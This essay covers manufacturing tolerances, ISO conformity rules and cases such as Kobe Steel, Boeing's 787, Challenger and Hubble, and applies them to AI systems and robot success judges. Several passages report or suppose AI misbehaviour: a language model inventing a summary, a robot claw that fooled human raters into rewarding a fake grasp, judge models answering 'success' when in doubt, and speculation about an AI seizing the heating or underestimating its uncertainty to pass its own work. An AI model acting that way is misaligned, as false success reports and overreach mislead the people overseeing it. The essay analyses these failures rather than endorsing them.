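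The experiment is easier with a simulated robot. Researchers could train the same arm with the 3 cm threshold, a higher one, and a condition on the brick's orientation, then use a separate test to count how many bricks it stacked. Popov and colleagues describe the failures but don't report how often each occurred. Repeating the comparison with current robots on several tasks would show how often a tighter threshold is enough.

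Accident investigations can't show how often meeting a specification produces something that works. People examined the ignition switch and the orbiter's software because something had gone badly wrong, and they don't hold public inquiries into parts that miss their limits but work for decades. To measure the rate, someone would have to choose finished jobs at random, including the uneventful ones, and check whether each met its specification and whether it worked.

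## Requirements that were tighter than the function needed

Two large cases of parts that missed their limits but kept working attracted public attention, one because staff had falsified test results for decades and the other because an engineer took his complaint to the US Senate. Both are relevant to whether extra precision brings a result closer to what its user wanted. Many people who write requirements assume that it does, or at least that it does no harm. A designer who knows that a pump works with any shaft between 29.959 and 29.980 mm may still halve the range, hoping for better pumps at a slightly higher price.

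### What a narrower limit does to a process

How much the price rises depends on the machine. Process capability compares the natural spread of a process with the tolerance it must meet. The usual index appears in NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a handbook page from the US government's measurement institute. It divides the width between the limits by six standard deviations of a stable process:

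Cp = (upper limit − lower limit) / 6σ

Suppose a lathe's shafts average 29.9695 mm, the midpoint of the limits, with a standard deviation σ of 0.0035 mm. Then Cp = 0.021/0.021 = 1, and each limit is three standard deviations from the average. If the sizes follow a normal curve, 0.27% of the shafts fall outside the limits. Halving the tolerance puts each limit 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and 13.4% of the same lathe's shafts fail.

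| Tolerance | Width (mm) | Cp | Shafts outside the limits | Shafts made per good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 0.0210 | 1.00 | 0.27% | 1.003 |
| Half | 0.0105 | 0.50 | 13.4% | 1.15 |
| A quarter | 0.00525 | 0.25 | 45.3% | 1.83 |
| A tenth | 0.0021 | 0.10 | 76.4% | 4.24 |

With the tolerance halved, an inspector rejects about 134 shafts in every thousand, and 131 of them would have worked in the pump.

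Real processes also drift off centre, which Cp doesn't measure because its formula doesn't include the average. NIST gives a second index, Cpk, which is the distance from the average to the nearer limit, divided by 3σ. If tool wear moves the average up to 29.973 mm, Cp is still 1, but Cpk is (29.980 − 29.973)/0.0105 = 0.67, and 2.3% of the shafts fail. With the tolerance halved, the same drift makes 31.5% fail.

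The last column of the table gives a rough ceiling on the cost of precision for a centred process, because a maker who can measure well enough can always meet a tighter limit by making more shafts and sorting them. Meeting a tolerance one-tenth as wide therefore needn't cost more than about 4.2 times as much per shaft, plus the cost of measuring. A better machine, like Mazda's grinder, may be cheaper than scrapping the rejected shafts.

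Whether tighter limits help the user depends on how the loss grows as a part departs from its target. The pumps don't improve under ISO 8015's all-or-nothing reading, but they do under Taguchi's squared loss. The centred spacer machine from the earlier comparison has a σ of 0.0333 mm and limits 0.1 mm either side of the target. Sorting to those limits leaves an average loss of $5.41 per spacer, and sorting to limits half as wide leaves $3.06. But the narrower limits require the maker to produce about 15 more spacers for every hundred good ones, so even under Taguchi's loss they are worthwhile only if a spacer costs less than about $15 to make.

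### Decades of altered test results

In October 2017 Kobe Steel, a Japanese maker of steel, aluminium and copper, announced that its staff had falsified inspection data. It eventually counted 688 customers who had received nonconforming products, though this total can count the same firm more than once. The company's full report in Japanese, *当社グループにおける不適切行為に関するご報告* (2018), describes the falsification site by site. Staff altered results that missed a customer's specification and made up results for tests nobody had done.

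| Site and product | What the customer required | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Moka, aluminium sheet | Strength and other properties within agreed limits | Rewrote failing results in the test system |
| Chofu, copper strip | A measured "spring limit", for which the plant had no instrument | Entered a figure from a conversion table |
| Daian, vacuum chambers | A leak test | Stopped testing and produced charts showing a pass |
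| Shinko Kohan Kako, steel plate | Thickness measured at six points | Measured two points and reported six |

At Moka the practice dated from the 1970s at the latest. Staff learned from their predecessors roughly how far a result could miss the specification before the customer would complain. In effect, they worked to a second, wider limit that no designer had set or customer had seen.

Staff called the practice *tokusai*, Japanese for special acceptance. The word ordinarily means a concession the customer has agreed to, but at Moka it meant rewriting the result without asking the customer. One plant manager heard a "tokusai rate" reported at half-yearly budget meetings. At the Hatano copper-tube plant, staff kept a spreadsheet of past alterations, listing the customer, the product and the true measurements. If a new batch failed and a similar product was on the list, an inspector could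 alter the result without consulting anyone.

In its English summary, Kobe Steel (2018) partly blamed "customer specifications not matched to process capability". Plants had accepted orders without checking what their lines could reliably make. The mismatch was worst for two copper products at Chofu, where a manager heard in December 2013 that the products' electrical conductivity was extremely likely to miss the customer's specification. The problem was smaller across the whole business, and Kobe Steel (2017) put the affected products at several percent of annual sales.

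If the plants had scrapped or reworked everything that failed, they would have missed delivery dates and risked losing orders. Some asked customers to relax a specification, but few customers agreed once they had a contract. The manager at Shinko Kohan Kako cut the number of measuring points only after the customer had refused to reduce it. Other plants never asked, because they feared the customer would discover the earlier falsification or demand a lower price.

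Tight requirements were only part of the cause. The company also blamed test systems that let staff overwrite results, and employees' weak regard for contracts. Daian dropped the leak test because it was short of staff, not because a limit was too tight.

Later checks found little harm. Kobe Steel's *Update on Safety Verification* (2019) reported that all 688 customers had either no safety problems or no immediate ones. Subaru had already checked the affected materials it bought directly or through suppliers. Its *神戸製鋼所の不適切行為に伴うＳＵＢＡＲＵ製自動車への影響について（最終報）* (2018) concluded that the materials met Subaru's own quality standards and that its cars were unaffected.

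These results suggest that many specifications contained more margin than the products had needed so far. But Kobe Steel and its customers both had reasons to hope the checks would find nothing wrong, and "no immediate problems" doesn't rule out later ones. At several plants, staff had altered a result only when they thought the miss was harmless, so the checks mostly covered small misses. If customers had relaxed every limit by 5%, some plants might have started missing the new limits too. The staff who judged the misses harmless also knew little about the finished cars and aircraft. Kobe Steel acknowledged that a materials maker can't easily judge how a nonconforming product will affect what the customer builds from it.

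### Five thousandths of an inch

In 2024, people still disagreed about whether Boeing's limit on gaps in the 787 fuselage was too tight. The fuselage is made of large carbon-composite sections, and workers are supposed to fill any gap larger than 0.005 inches (0.127 mm) where two sections meet with thin pieces called shims. According to the Chronicle, the skin, fasteners and fittings expand and contract with temperature, so an unfilled gap could let the sections move slightly against each other and wear out early.

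In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration halted deliveries of Boeing's 787 after finding production flaws, including unacceptable gaps. It later approved Boeing's plans to change its production and quality control, according to Michigan Public (2024).

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate committee in April 2024 that Boeing still wasn't measuring the gaps properly. Boeing's specification allows workers to press the parts together with only 10 pounds of force per foot while they measure. Salehpour (2024) alleged that Boeing had raised the force to about 165 times the proper level to speed up production. That much force could close a gap during measurement, so the worker would see no need for a shim and the joint would stay under strain.

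The published figures are hard to reconcile. Fortune (2024) reported Salehpour's statement that 98.7% of 29 inspected aircraft had gaps over the limit, while The Chronicle gave his figure as nearly 99% of 26 aircraft. Neither can be a share of whole aircraft, because 28 out of 29 is 96.6% and 25 out of 26 is 96.2%. He may have been counting joints or individual measurements. Boeing officials, by contrast, said that 99% of the time the gap was no more than 0.005 inches once the fasteners had pulled the parts together, according to Fortune (2024). Salehpour's and Boeing's claims could both be true if they measured the gaps under different forces.

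Boeing's main argument was that the gaps don't matter. The first 787s had them, including a ground-test aircraft that Boeing put through the loads and pressure changes of 165,000 simulated flights, or three and a half lifetimes. It suffered no structural damage. Hart-Smith, a former Boeing expert on composites whom the company had sidelined after he criticised the 787, independently reached a similar conclusion. HeraldNet reported that he used Boeing's measurements to calculate that closing a gap would begin to damage the skin around the fasteners when the gap was just over 0.1 inches. That is 20 times the limit and larger than any gap Boeing had measured. He didn't have all of Boeing's data, and he still criticised the company.

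The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of damage. Hart-Smith calculated the strain from pulling a gap closed, whereas Salehpour also worried about wear from a gap that stays open. A limit could be far too tight for strain but about right for wear. The ground test is better evidence on wear because it put a whole aircraft through repeated loads, but it covered only one aircraft over five years, and Salehpour's explanation also depends on temperature changes. The evidence gives good reason to think that 0.005 inches is stricter than immediate strength requires, but it doesn't show how much larger the gaps could safely be over decades of service.

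Boeing could have asked for a wider limit before it built aircraft that did not meet the existing one. Its test results might then have supported a change to the specification. Instead, Boeing presented them after a regulator had found the gaps, so they looked like an excuse.

### When misses become normal

A limit that people can't meet may also weaken other limits. Kobe Steel's Moka plant and some of its other plants had internal limits stricter than their customers'. Managers intended these as an early warning, so that a plant would improve its process before it shipped anything the customer could reject. But some of the internal limits were impossible to meet, and Kobe Steel found that staff began to falsify results to get round them. The company believed that once people had learned to ignore the internal limits, some came to take the customers' limits lightly too. Its remedy was to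 judge shipments against the customer's specification alone.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a more dangerous kind of drift. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers expected that hot gas would never damage them. When engineers found erosion on some rings after a flight, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and flights continued. The accepted damage became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On a very cold morning in January 1986, a joint leaked, Challenger broke apart and all seven people on board died. In Vaughan's account, the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures and given their reasons openly, unlike the staff at Moka.

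For years, the two histories looked much the same to the people involved. Products missed a requirement, nothing terrible happened, and they concluded that the requirement was too strict. A run of successes is weak evidence for that conclusion. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) that all 24 would be safe.

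A long series of concessions may therefore mean that the product is close to failing, not that the tolerance is too tight. To find out which, someone has to deliberately test parts beyond the limit under the worst conditions they will meet. For the pump, that could mean running shafts of 29.985 and 29.990 mm at the highest working temperature. If they run well, the designer can change the limit on the drawing. Everyone then works to the new limit, and a part that misses it is again a cause for concern.

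### Giving an AI system a limit it cannot hold

An AI system with an unnecessarily tight limit might respond in some of the same ways as a factory. The best evidence so far concerns false reports of success. Like the staff at Chofu, who had no instrument to measure the spring limit, the language model that invented a summary had no honest way to obtain the required result. But the model's task was on a screen, and the obstacle was missing information, not a narrow tolerance. Extending this evidence to a robot that falsifies a shaft's diameter requires an inference, though a fairly small one if the robot writes its own inspection report.

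The risk of wasted effort is also an inference, but it follows from the arithmetic. An AI system supplying 1,000 shafts to a tenth of the original tolerance, on the same lathe, will make about 4,240 and scrap 3,240. A human machinist would probably complain long before scrapping that many, but an AI system might not, particularly if its instructions reward finished shafts without accounting for wasted steel.

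More intrusive action is harder to predict. A steel shaft 30 mm across grows by about 0.00035 mm for each degree Celsius, so a change of six degrees in the workshop alters it by 0.002 mm. That is a tenth of the original tolerance but nearly all of the narrowest one in the table. A system working to the narrowest tolerance would have a reason to take control of the heating, keep the door shut and perhaps stop a neighbouring machine that shakes the floor. Each step would help the shaft meet its tolerance but may annoy or harm everyone else. The quantilizer calculation also suggested that a tolerance few ordinary methods can meet allows more extreme ones. None of the studies described so far reports a robot taking such steps because its tolerance was too tight.

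An AI system with a memory of earlier jobs could also build up its own version of the Hatano spreadsheet. If a person once accepted a shaft of 29.982 mm, the system might treat that decision as permission for the next one. This too is speculation, but a simple remedy is to state in the concession record that it covers no other part.

Refusal would sometimes be the best response. Kobe Steel now considers the variation in its processes when it decides whether to accept an order, according to its *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee’s Investigation* (2018). An AI system could do the same by making 50 trial shafts, enough to estimate σ to within about 20%. It could then report that the lathe has a Cp of about 0.5 for this tolerance and would scrap roughly one shaft in seven. If it refused without giving these figures, the person couldn't tell whether to widen the limit,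 pay for a grinder or accept the scrap. A system that refused every job with a Cp below 1 would also turn down work that is sensible when shafts are cheap and easy to measure.

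## Deciding conformity when measurement is uncertain

A factory that scraps one shaft in seven has to choose which ones by their readings. Suppose a drawing asks for a shaft of 30 ± 0.1 mm, and the inspector's micrometer has a standard uncertainty u of 0.02 mm. A shaft that reads 30.09 mm is within the upper limit of 30.1 mm, but there is a 31% chance that its true size is over the limit. If it reads 30.11 mm, the chance is 69%. Neither reading proves that the shaft conforms or that it doesn't. (These percentages assume that the errors follow a normal curve and that the inspector knew nothing about the shaft before measuring it.)

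For drawings that follow ISO's system, ISO 14253-1 (2017) gives the default rule for deciding conformity when measurement is uncertain. The maker and buyer can agree on a different rule, but they have to put it in writing, for instance in the contract or on the drawing.

### Who has to prove what

A supplier who delivers the shaft has to verify that it conforms, which by default means at least a 95% probability that its true size is within the limits. On a normal curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.65 standard deviations above the average, so a reading 1.65u below the upper limit leaves a 5% chance that the shaft is too large. The supplier has to keep readings at least this far inside each limit, a margin called the guard band. Here the guard band is 1.65 × 0.02 = 0.033 mm, so the supplier may pass readings from 29.933 to 30.067 mm.

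A customer who wants to reject the shaft must show that it does not conform, again with a probability of at least 95%. The guard bands then lie outside the specification limits, so the customer may reject the shaft only if the measured value is below 29.867 mm or above 30.133 mm.

| Reading (mm) | Chance that the shaft conforms | Supplier who measures | Customer who measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.050 | 99.4% | May pass it | Must accept it |
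| 30.080 | 84% | May not pass it | Must accept it |
| 30.120 | 16% | May not pass it | Must accept it |
| 30.140 | 2% | May not pass it | May reject it |

The principle is that uncertainty counts against whichever party verifies conformity, even if that party pays an outside laboratory to measure. Each side therefore has a reason to measure well. With a better instrument that reduced u to 0.005 mm, the supplier could pass readings up to 30.092 mm and scrap fewer good shafts.

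Police officers who issue speeding tickets are in the customer's position. JCGM (2012), a guide republished by OIML, gives the example of a radar with an uncertainty of 2% on a road with a 100 km/h limit. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

If a shaft measures between 30.067 and 30.133 mm, or falls in the matching band around the lower limit, the supplier cannot prove that it conforms and the customer cannot prove that it doesn't. A customer who measures 30.12 mm therefore has to keep the shaft, even though it is probably too large. The customer's main protection is that suppliers customarily provide proof of conformity with everything they deliver.

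A reseller can get stuck in this zone because it is both a customer and a supplier. If its own reading is 30.08 mm, it can neither send the shaft back nor certify it to the next buyer. ISO suggests that the reseller use the original supplier's result instead. If the supplier read 30.06 mm, that was a valid pass, and a difference of 0.02 mm between two such readings is normal. A company that resells parts from an AI-run workshop would be in the same position, so it should ask for the measurements along with the parts.

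The factor of 1.65 holds only when u is small compared with the tolerance. As u grows, the same reading could come from a shaft that is too large or one that is too small, and the guard band has to cover both risks. At a u of 0.051 mm, the factor reaches 1.96 and the only reading that passes is exactly 30.000 mm. An inspector whose u is larger than that couldn't pass any shaft, even a perfect one. Earlier editions of the standard used a guard band of 2u throughout, which would have narrowed the supplier's range to 29.940–30.060 mm. ISO changed the rule because a fixed guard band could make production needlessly expensive.

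### Taking the reading at face value

Many buyers and sellers use a simpler rule and accept any shaft whose reading is between 29.9 and 30.1 mm. JCGM calls this simple acceptance or shared risk, because each side bears the consequences of some wrong decisions. When a reading is exactly at a limit, the chance of a wrong decision is 50% whether they accept or reject the shaft.

Compared with ISO's default, simple acceptance favors whoever does the measuring. A supplier who measures can pass readings up to 30.100 mm instead of 30.067 mm, so the customer receives more bad shafts. A customer who measures can reject all readings above 30.100 mm instead of only those above 30.133 mm, so more good shafts are returned to the supplier.

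The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of testing laboratories, doesn't accept this rule on its own. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) explains why with an example, scaled here to the shaft, in which the reading is 30.05 mm. The shaft almost certainly conforms if u is 0.01 mm, but the probability of conformity falls to 37% if u is 0.2 mm and to 8% if u is 1 mm. Simple acceptance passes the shaft in all three cases. Customers sometimes say they accept the risk of ignoring uncertainty, but UKAS replies that they can't accept a risk nobody has defined. It allows simple acceptance if the two sides also agree on a maximum uncertainty.

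One such cap, used in the legal inspection of measuring instruments according to JCGM, limits 2u to a third of the permitted error. For a shaft of 30 ± 0.1 mm, this would limit u to 0.017 mm, so the inspector would need a slightly better micrometer.

Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, point out that estimating the uncertainty is a technical job, but choosing the decision rule is a business decision about costs. Suppose that scrapping a good shaft wastes $5 and passing a bad one costs $50. The factory should pass a shaft if its chance of being bad is below 5/55, or 9%, which means accepting readings up to 30.073 mm. If a bad shaft would wreck a $5,000 machine, the chance has to be below 0.1%, and the highest acceptable reading falls to 30.038 mm. By the same arithmetic, ISO's 95% is the right figure when passing a bad shaft costs 19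 times as much as scrapping a good one.

All of these rules leave out what the factory knows about its own process. ISO deliberately ignores this knowledge to keep the rule simple and so that a customer needn't take the supplier's word for it. But the knowledge can matter a great deal. If the lathe's shafts average 30 mm with a standard deviation of 0.03 mm, very few are as large as 30.1 mm. A reading of 30.08 mm is then probably partly measurement error, and the chance that the shaft conforms is about 99.6%, not 84%.

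JCGM applies this to a whole production process. A machine makes resistors specified at 1,500 ± 0.2 ohms, and 10 in every 100 fall outside the limits. The factory measures them with a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms and uses a guard band of 0.02 ohms. Of every 100 resistors, it accepts 84, of which one is bad, and rejects 16, of which seven are good. Inspection cuts the share of bad resistors from 10% to about 1%, but 44% of the rejects are good. A wider guard band would let fewer bad resistors through and reject more good ones.

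### When the two sides disagree about the uncertainty

The supplier's guard band depends on the supplier's own estimate of u. Suppose the supplier puts u at 0.02 mm and passes a shaft that reads 30.06 mm. If u is really 0.03 mm, as the customer thinks, the guard band is 0.050 mm, the highest acceptable reading is 30.050 mm, and the shaft should have failed.

ISO 14253-3 (2011) gives a procedure for settling this kind of dispute. The burden is on the party who stated the uncertainty, usually the supplier.

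1. The two sides may simply agree on one of the two figures, or on a new one.
2. If the customer wants more than a bare number, the supplier has to prepare an uncertainty budget, a list of the sources of error and the size of each, and show it to the customer.
3. If they disagree about one item, the supplier revises it and recalculates u. If they disagree about the budget in general, they work through it from the beginning and settle each stage before going on to the next.
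4. If they still can't agree, a third party evaluates the budget, and its result stands. They can also bring in the third party earlier.

In the example, the customer may suspect that the supplier ignored differences between the people who use the micrometer. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so including an omitted error of 0.022 mm would raise u from 0.02 to √(0.02² + 0.022²) ≈ 0.03 mm. The supplier can check for these differences by asking several people to measure the same shaft.

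ISO recommends that the parties agree on the measurement uncertainty before signing the contract, when a dispute costs less and is less heated. Two competent people can honestly arrive at different figures for it because their experience and assumptions differ. They can also both miss the same error, such as a micrometer that always reads low.

### When an AI system passes its own work

An AI system that makes a shaft, measures it and reports that it conforms is in the supplier's position. Under ISO's rule, the uncertainty counts against the system, so a reading of 30.08 mm does not pass. Because the system estimates u, it could widen its acceptance range by underestimating u. If it reported a u of 0.002 mm, it would pass readings up to 30.097 mm. Whoever relies on the report should be able to ask for the uncertainty budget, as a customer can, and should have someone else check it.

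The system also needs a way to handle doubtful parts. UKAS describes a rule with three outcomes: accept a part if the chance that it conforms is at least 95%, reject it if the chance is 90% or less, and set it aside otherwise. A robot could measure the parts it sets aside with a better instrument or ask a person to look at them. If its instructions allow only "done" and "failed", it has to classify every doubtful part as one or the other.

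Robots often certify their work with much weaker evidence than a micrometer reading. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot that either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg in a socket, varying the objects' position and friction so that some attempts failed. A simple check, based only on data from the robot's joints, judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Among the 500 attempts collected for each task that passed this check, 47.6% of the cube transfers and 31.8% of the peg insertions had actually failed.

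Bedi provoked the failures and used a deliberately simple check, so we shouldn't expect these rates from a working robot. The experiment is more useful for showing which evidence would have caught the failures. He trained one detector on the joint data and another on a camera image of the final state. For the peg, the joint-data detector caught 65% of the false successes and the image detector caught 94%. The 65% is optimistic, because that detector relied on tiny differences in speed that noise in real sensors would hide. In measurement terms, the arm's position is a reading of the peg's position, and its uncertainty may be larger than the tolerance.

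### How often automated judges are wrong

For tasks such as inserting a peg or folding a cloth, developers increasingly give an AI model a video of the attempt and ask whether the attempt succeeded. Because the answer is yes or no, the model has two error rates instead of a measurement uncertainty u: how often it rejects successful attempts and how often it accepts failed ones.

Suppose a judge passes 98% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 900 are good. The judge passes 882 of these and 10 of the 100 bad ones, so 10 of the 892 it passes, or 1.1%, are bad. If only 500 of the attempts are good, it passes 490 good ones and 50 bad ones, and 9.3% of the passed work is bad. The judge is exactly as accurate as before, but the robot has got worse. In general, if a share g of attempts is good, and the judge passes a share a of the good ones and a share b of the bad ones, then

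bad share of passed work = b(1 − g) / [ag + b(1 − g)].

A person who knows only that the judge passed the work therefore can't tell how much to trust it. The resistor factory had the same problem, but it knew its machine well. A robot that has just started a new task may have no track record, and its success rate is likely to be lowest then.

Few studies report both error rates for real robots. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper about a model that generates videos of robots at work, reports both. It used GPT-5 as the judge and tested it on 100 real videos that people had labelled, half of them successes. GPT-5 passed 10% of the failures, as in the worked example, but only 66% of the successes. Because the test included only 50 failures, the true rate at which GPT-5 passes failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

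Other studies report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge gets right. The judge in the worked example would score 94%. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) found that current models reach about this level in one setting and fall well short of it in another. Chen trained the RoboJev model to judge robot videos. On 268 attempts by a type of robot arm in its training data, it scored 95%, GPT-6 Astra 93% and Claude Opus 5.5 92%. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups outside that data, the scores were 78%, 78% and 74%. The ranking means little because RoboJev saw more frames of each attempt. But the two general-purpose models had no special training on the first robot, and their scores still dropped about as much as RoboJev's, which suggests that many of the new videos were harder to judge.

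Tasks that depend on contact between parts seem to be the hardest to judge. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. On precise assembly, such as seating a peg, no judge scored above 60%, where guessing would score 50%. *FailBench* did not test the newest models in Chen's comparison, so the best score on assembly may be higher now.

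The table shows what such scores would mean for passed work. The last two rows assume that the judge is equally accurate on good and bad attempts.

| Judge | Good work passed | Bad work passed | Bad share of passed work, 90% of attempts good | Bad share of passed work, 50% of attempts good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 98% | 10% | 1.1% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 in *OSCAR* | 66% | 10% | 1.7% | 13% |
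| RoboJev on unfamiliar setups | 78% | 22% | 3.0% | 22% |
| Best score on precise assembly | 60% | 40% | 6.9% | 40% |

In the last row, inspection hardly helps. When half the batch is bad, 40% of the work the judge accepts is still bad, and the judge also rejects 40% of the good work.

The assumption that a judge is equally accurate on successes and failures may be badly wrong for a particular judge. In one part of FailBench, a specialised detector called RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly, but also called 28 of the 30 successes failures. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6% on their own test, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have done nearly as well. Anyone buying a judge should ask for its error rates on successes and failures separately, rather than rely on a single accuracy figure.

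Judges also differ in how they treat doubt. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B-it wrote before giving wrong answers. The model often wrote that it couldn't tell whether, say, a toy was inside a drawer or only at its edge, and then answered "success" anyway. They read only a small share of the errors, and GPT-5 in *OSCAR* tended to do the opposite. But answering "success" when in doubt reverses ISO's rule for suppliers, under which a doubtful part doesn't pass.

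Some uncertainty comes from the video itself. Chen had a person label 200 videos that robot owners had posted publicly, and 65 didn't show clearly whether the robot had succeeded. Chen left these out of the scores, and RoboJev was right on 93% of the rest. But a judge in use would also be given unclear videos, and would need a way to set them aside or request another camera angle.

RoboJev gives a probability of success, and Chen counts anything above 50% as a pass, which is simple acceptance. Raising the threshold to 95% would work like a guard band if the probabilities were right. They were off by about 3 percentage points on average on the familiar robot, but by about 15 on the unfamiliar setups, where they were mostly too low and a 95% threshold would probably reject a lot of good work. The judge's estimate of its own uncertainty is therefore as open to dispute as a supplier's, and anyone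 using the judge needs evidence that its probabilities are accurate in the setting where it will be used.

UKAS suggests a way to get that evidence. When a human examiner classifies something by eye, such as how much a fabric has faded, a laboratory can't state a u for the answer "moderate", but it can regularly test the examiner on samples whose correct classification it knows. In one of UKAS's examples, an examiner must be right at least 99.5% of the time in a daily test. A robot's owner could test its judge the same way, on recorded attempts that people have inspected by hand. To be 95% confident that the judge passes no more than 10% of bad work, the owner would need to show it 29 failures and see it reject them all, by the same calculation that gave 59 pumps in the leak test. For a limit of 1%, the owner would need 299 failures. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten would need about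 3,000 attempts to produce that many.

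## Measurements that were faulty or could be deceived

A guard band covers only the uncertainty that the inspector has estimated. Suppose a micrometer always reads 0.1 mm low and nobody has noticed. A shaft of 30.15 mm then reads 30.05 mm and passes an upper limit of 30.1 mm, even with the supplier's guard band of 0.033 mm. Averaging a hundred readings would only make the inspector more confident in the wrong figure. A guard band may also fail when the maker's choices depend on the test, because the maker can end up producing the parts that the test mismeasures.

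### A mirror polished to the wrong shape

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope on 24 April 1990 and announced two months later that the telescope could not focus properly. It was supposed to put 70% of a star's light within 0.1 arcseconds of the centre of the image, but it spread that light over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traced the fault to the main mirror, a glass disc 2.4 m across that the Perkin-Elmer Corporation had finished polishing in 1981.

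Opticians can easily test a spherical mirror, but Hubble's had to be a hyperboloid, which differs slightly from a sphere. So they used a null corrector, a set of small optical parts that reshapes a beam of light so that a mirror of the right shape looks spherical. The returning light formed a pattern of stripes, which were straight if the mirror matched the shape the null corrector was built to test for. When the stripes bent, the opticians polished the glass a little more and tested again.

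Perkin-Elmer's null corrector contained two small mirrors and a lens, and the template it produced was accurate only if the gaps between them were correct to 0.01 mm. To position the lens, technicians used a metal rod of known length and located its end by reflecting light off it. A cap with a small hole kept the light centred on the rod. Some of the cap's non-reflecting coating had broken away beside the hole. The light probably reflected from this bare patch instead of the end of the rod, which put the lens 1.3 mm out of place, 130 times the permitted error.

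The original records were missing, so the investigators worked this out by repeating the procedure with the surviving equipment. They found the mistake easy to make. There had also been a warning when the adjusting screws couldn't move the lens far enough and someone had to add spacers.

Perkin-Elmer then polished the mirror precisely to the wrong shape. The mirror matched the template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, which was better than the contract required, but its true error was about 0.4 wavelengths, ten times the tolerance. The company believed the null corrector was accurate to 0.01 wavelengths, so a guard band of 1.65 times that figure would have been 0.017 wavelengths, far too small to catch the error.

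### The cruder instruments that disagreed

Two other instruments had shown the error before launch. One was an inverse null corrector, which imitated the reflection from a perfect main mirror so that technicians could align the equipment. The other was an older type of null corrector, made only of lenses, that the technicians used to measure the curvature at the mirror's centre.

| Instrument | Accuracy (wavelengths) | What it showed | What Perkin-Elmer concluded |
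|---|---|---|---|
| Main null corrector | 0.01 claimed, about 0.4 in fact | Mirror within 0.014 of the template | The mirror was right |
| Inverse null corrector | 0.14 | A clear error | The inverse null corrector was faulty |
| Lens-only null corrector | 0.02 | A clear error | This instrument was too imprecise to trust |

The accuracies of the last two instruments come from the later investigation. Neither could have confirmed the mirror's shape to 0.01 wavelengths, but both could detect an error of 0.4 wavelengths. If two instruments have independent standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, their results should rarely differ by more than 2√(u₁² + u₂²). For the main and lens-only null correctors, this threshold is 2√(0.01² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.045 wavelengths, and the actual disagreement was about nine times as large.

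Perkin-Elmer's staff were partly right about the inverse null corrector. Investigators found a mistake in its design calculations, though it explained only a small part of the error. The staff seem to have trusted whichever instrument was the most precise, when they should have checked whether the known faults of the cruder ones were large enough to explain the disagreement.

A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as its optical assembly. A much cheaper test could have caught an error that large, and an advisory group recommended simple checks, but the project was late and over budget, and nobody carried them out. NASA also had a second mirror from Eastman Kodak, which had tested it with null correctors of a different design. Either that mirror or Kodak's instruments could have served as a check. A second copy of Perkin-Elmer's device might not have helped, because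 technicians who set it up with the same rod and cap could have put its lens in the same wrong place, and the two copies would then have given matching results.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described its work in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Machine-learning tools both planned the experiments and interpreted the results. According to Chemistry World, the team reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

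X-ray diffraction provided the evidence that a powder contained the intended compound. X-rays scatter off the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal and form a pattern of peaks, which software compares with the pattern expected for that compound. A match is good evidence but not proof, because compounds with similar atoms in similar positions can produce patterns that are hard to tell apart.

In 2024 a published critique concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team replied in *Author Correction* that they had checked the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. They removed the other four from the total because diffraction alone was inconclusive. They also wrote that "new" had meant new to the system that predicted the materials, not necessarily new to science.

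The correction supports the software's reading of the patterns fairly well, and reviewers examined the new analysis. But the team used the same patterns and the same technique, so a weakness of X-ray diffraction could affect both analyses. A different kind of measurement would be a stronger check, as it would have been for Hubble. The test for success also didn't check the claim of novelty, because a powder can match its predicted pattern perfectly even if chemists have known the compound for decades.

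### A hand in front of the camera

In these two cases the instrument or the criterion was weak, but there is no sign that anyone's methods had adapted to the weakness. Such adaptation did occur with the robot claw, which moved in front of the camera and only appeared to hold an object. The claw came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a system without writing down a formula for success. They trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short clips, then trained the system to score well.

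According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, thick white lines added as depth cues stopped a robot hand from appearing to grasp an object when it hadn't. The people who were fooled might have judged ordinary failures quite accurately, since a clumsy hand that misses an object usually leaves a visible gap. Their difficulty with depth mattered because training produced more of whatever they approved. This is only an anecdote, and OpenAI doesn't say how often the trick worked.

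### Robots trained on a model's verdicts

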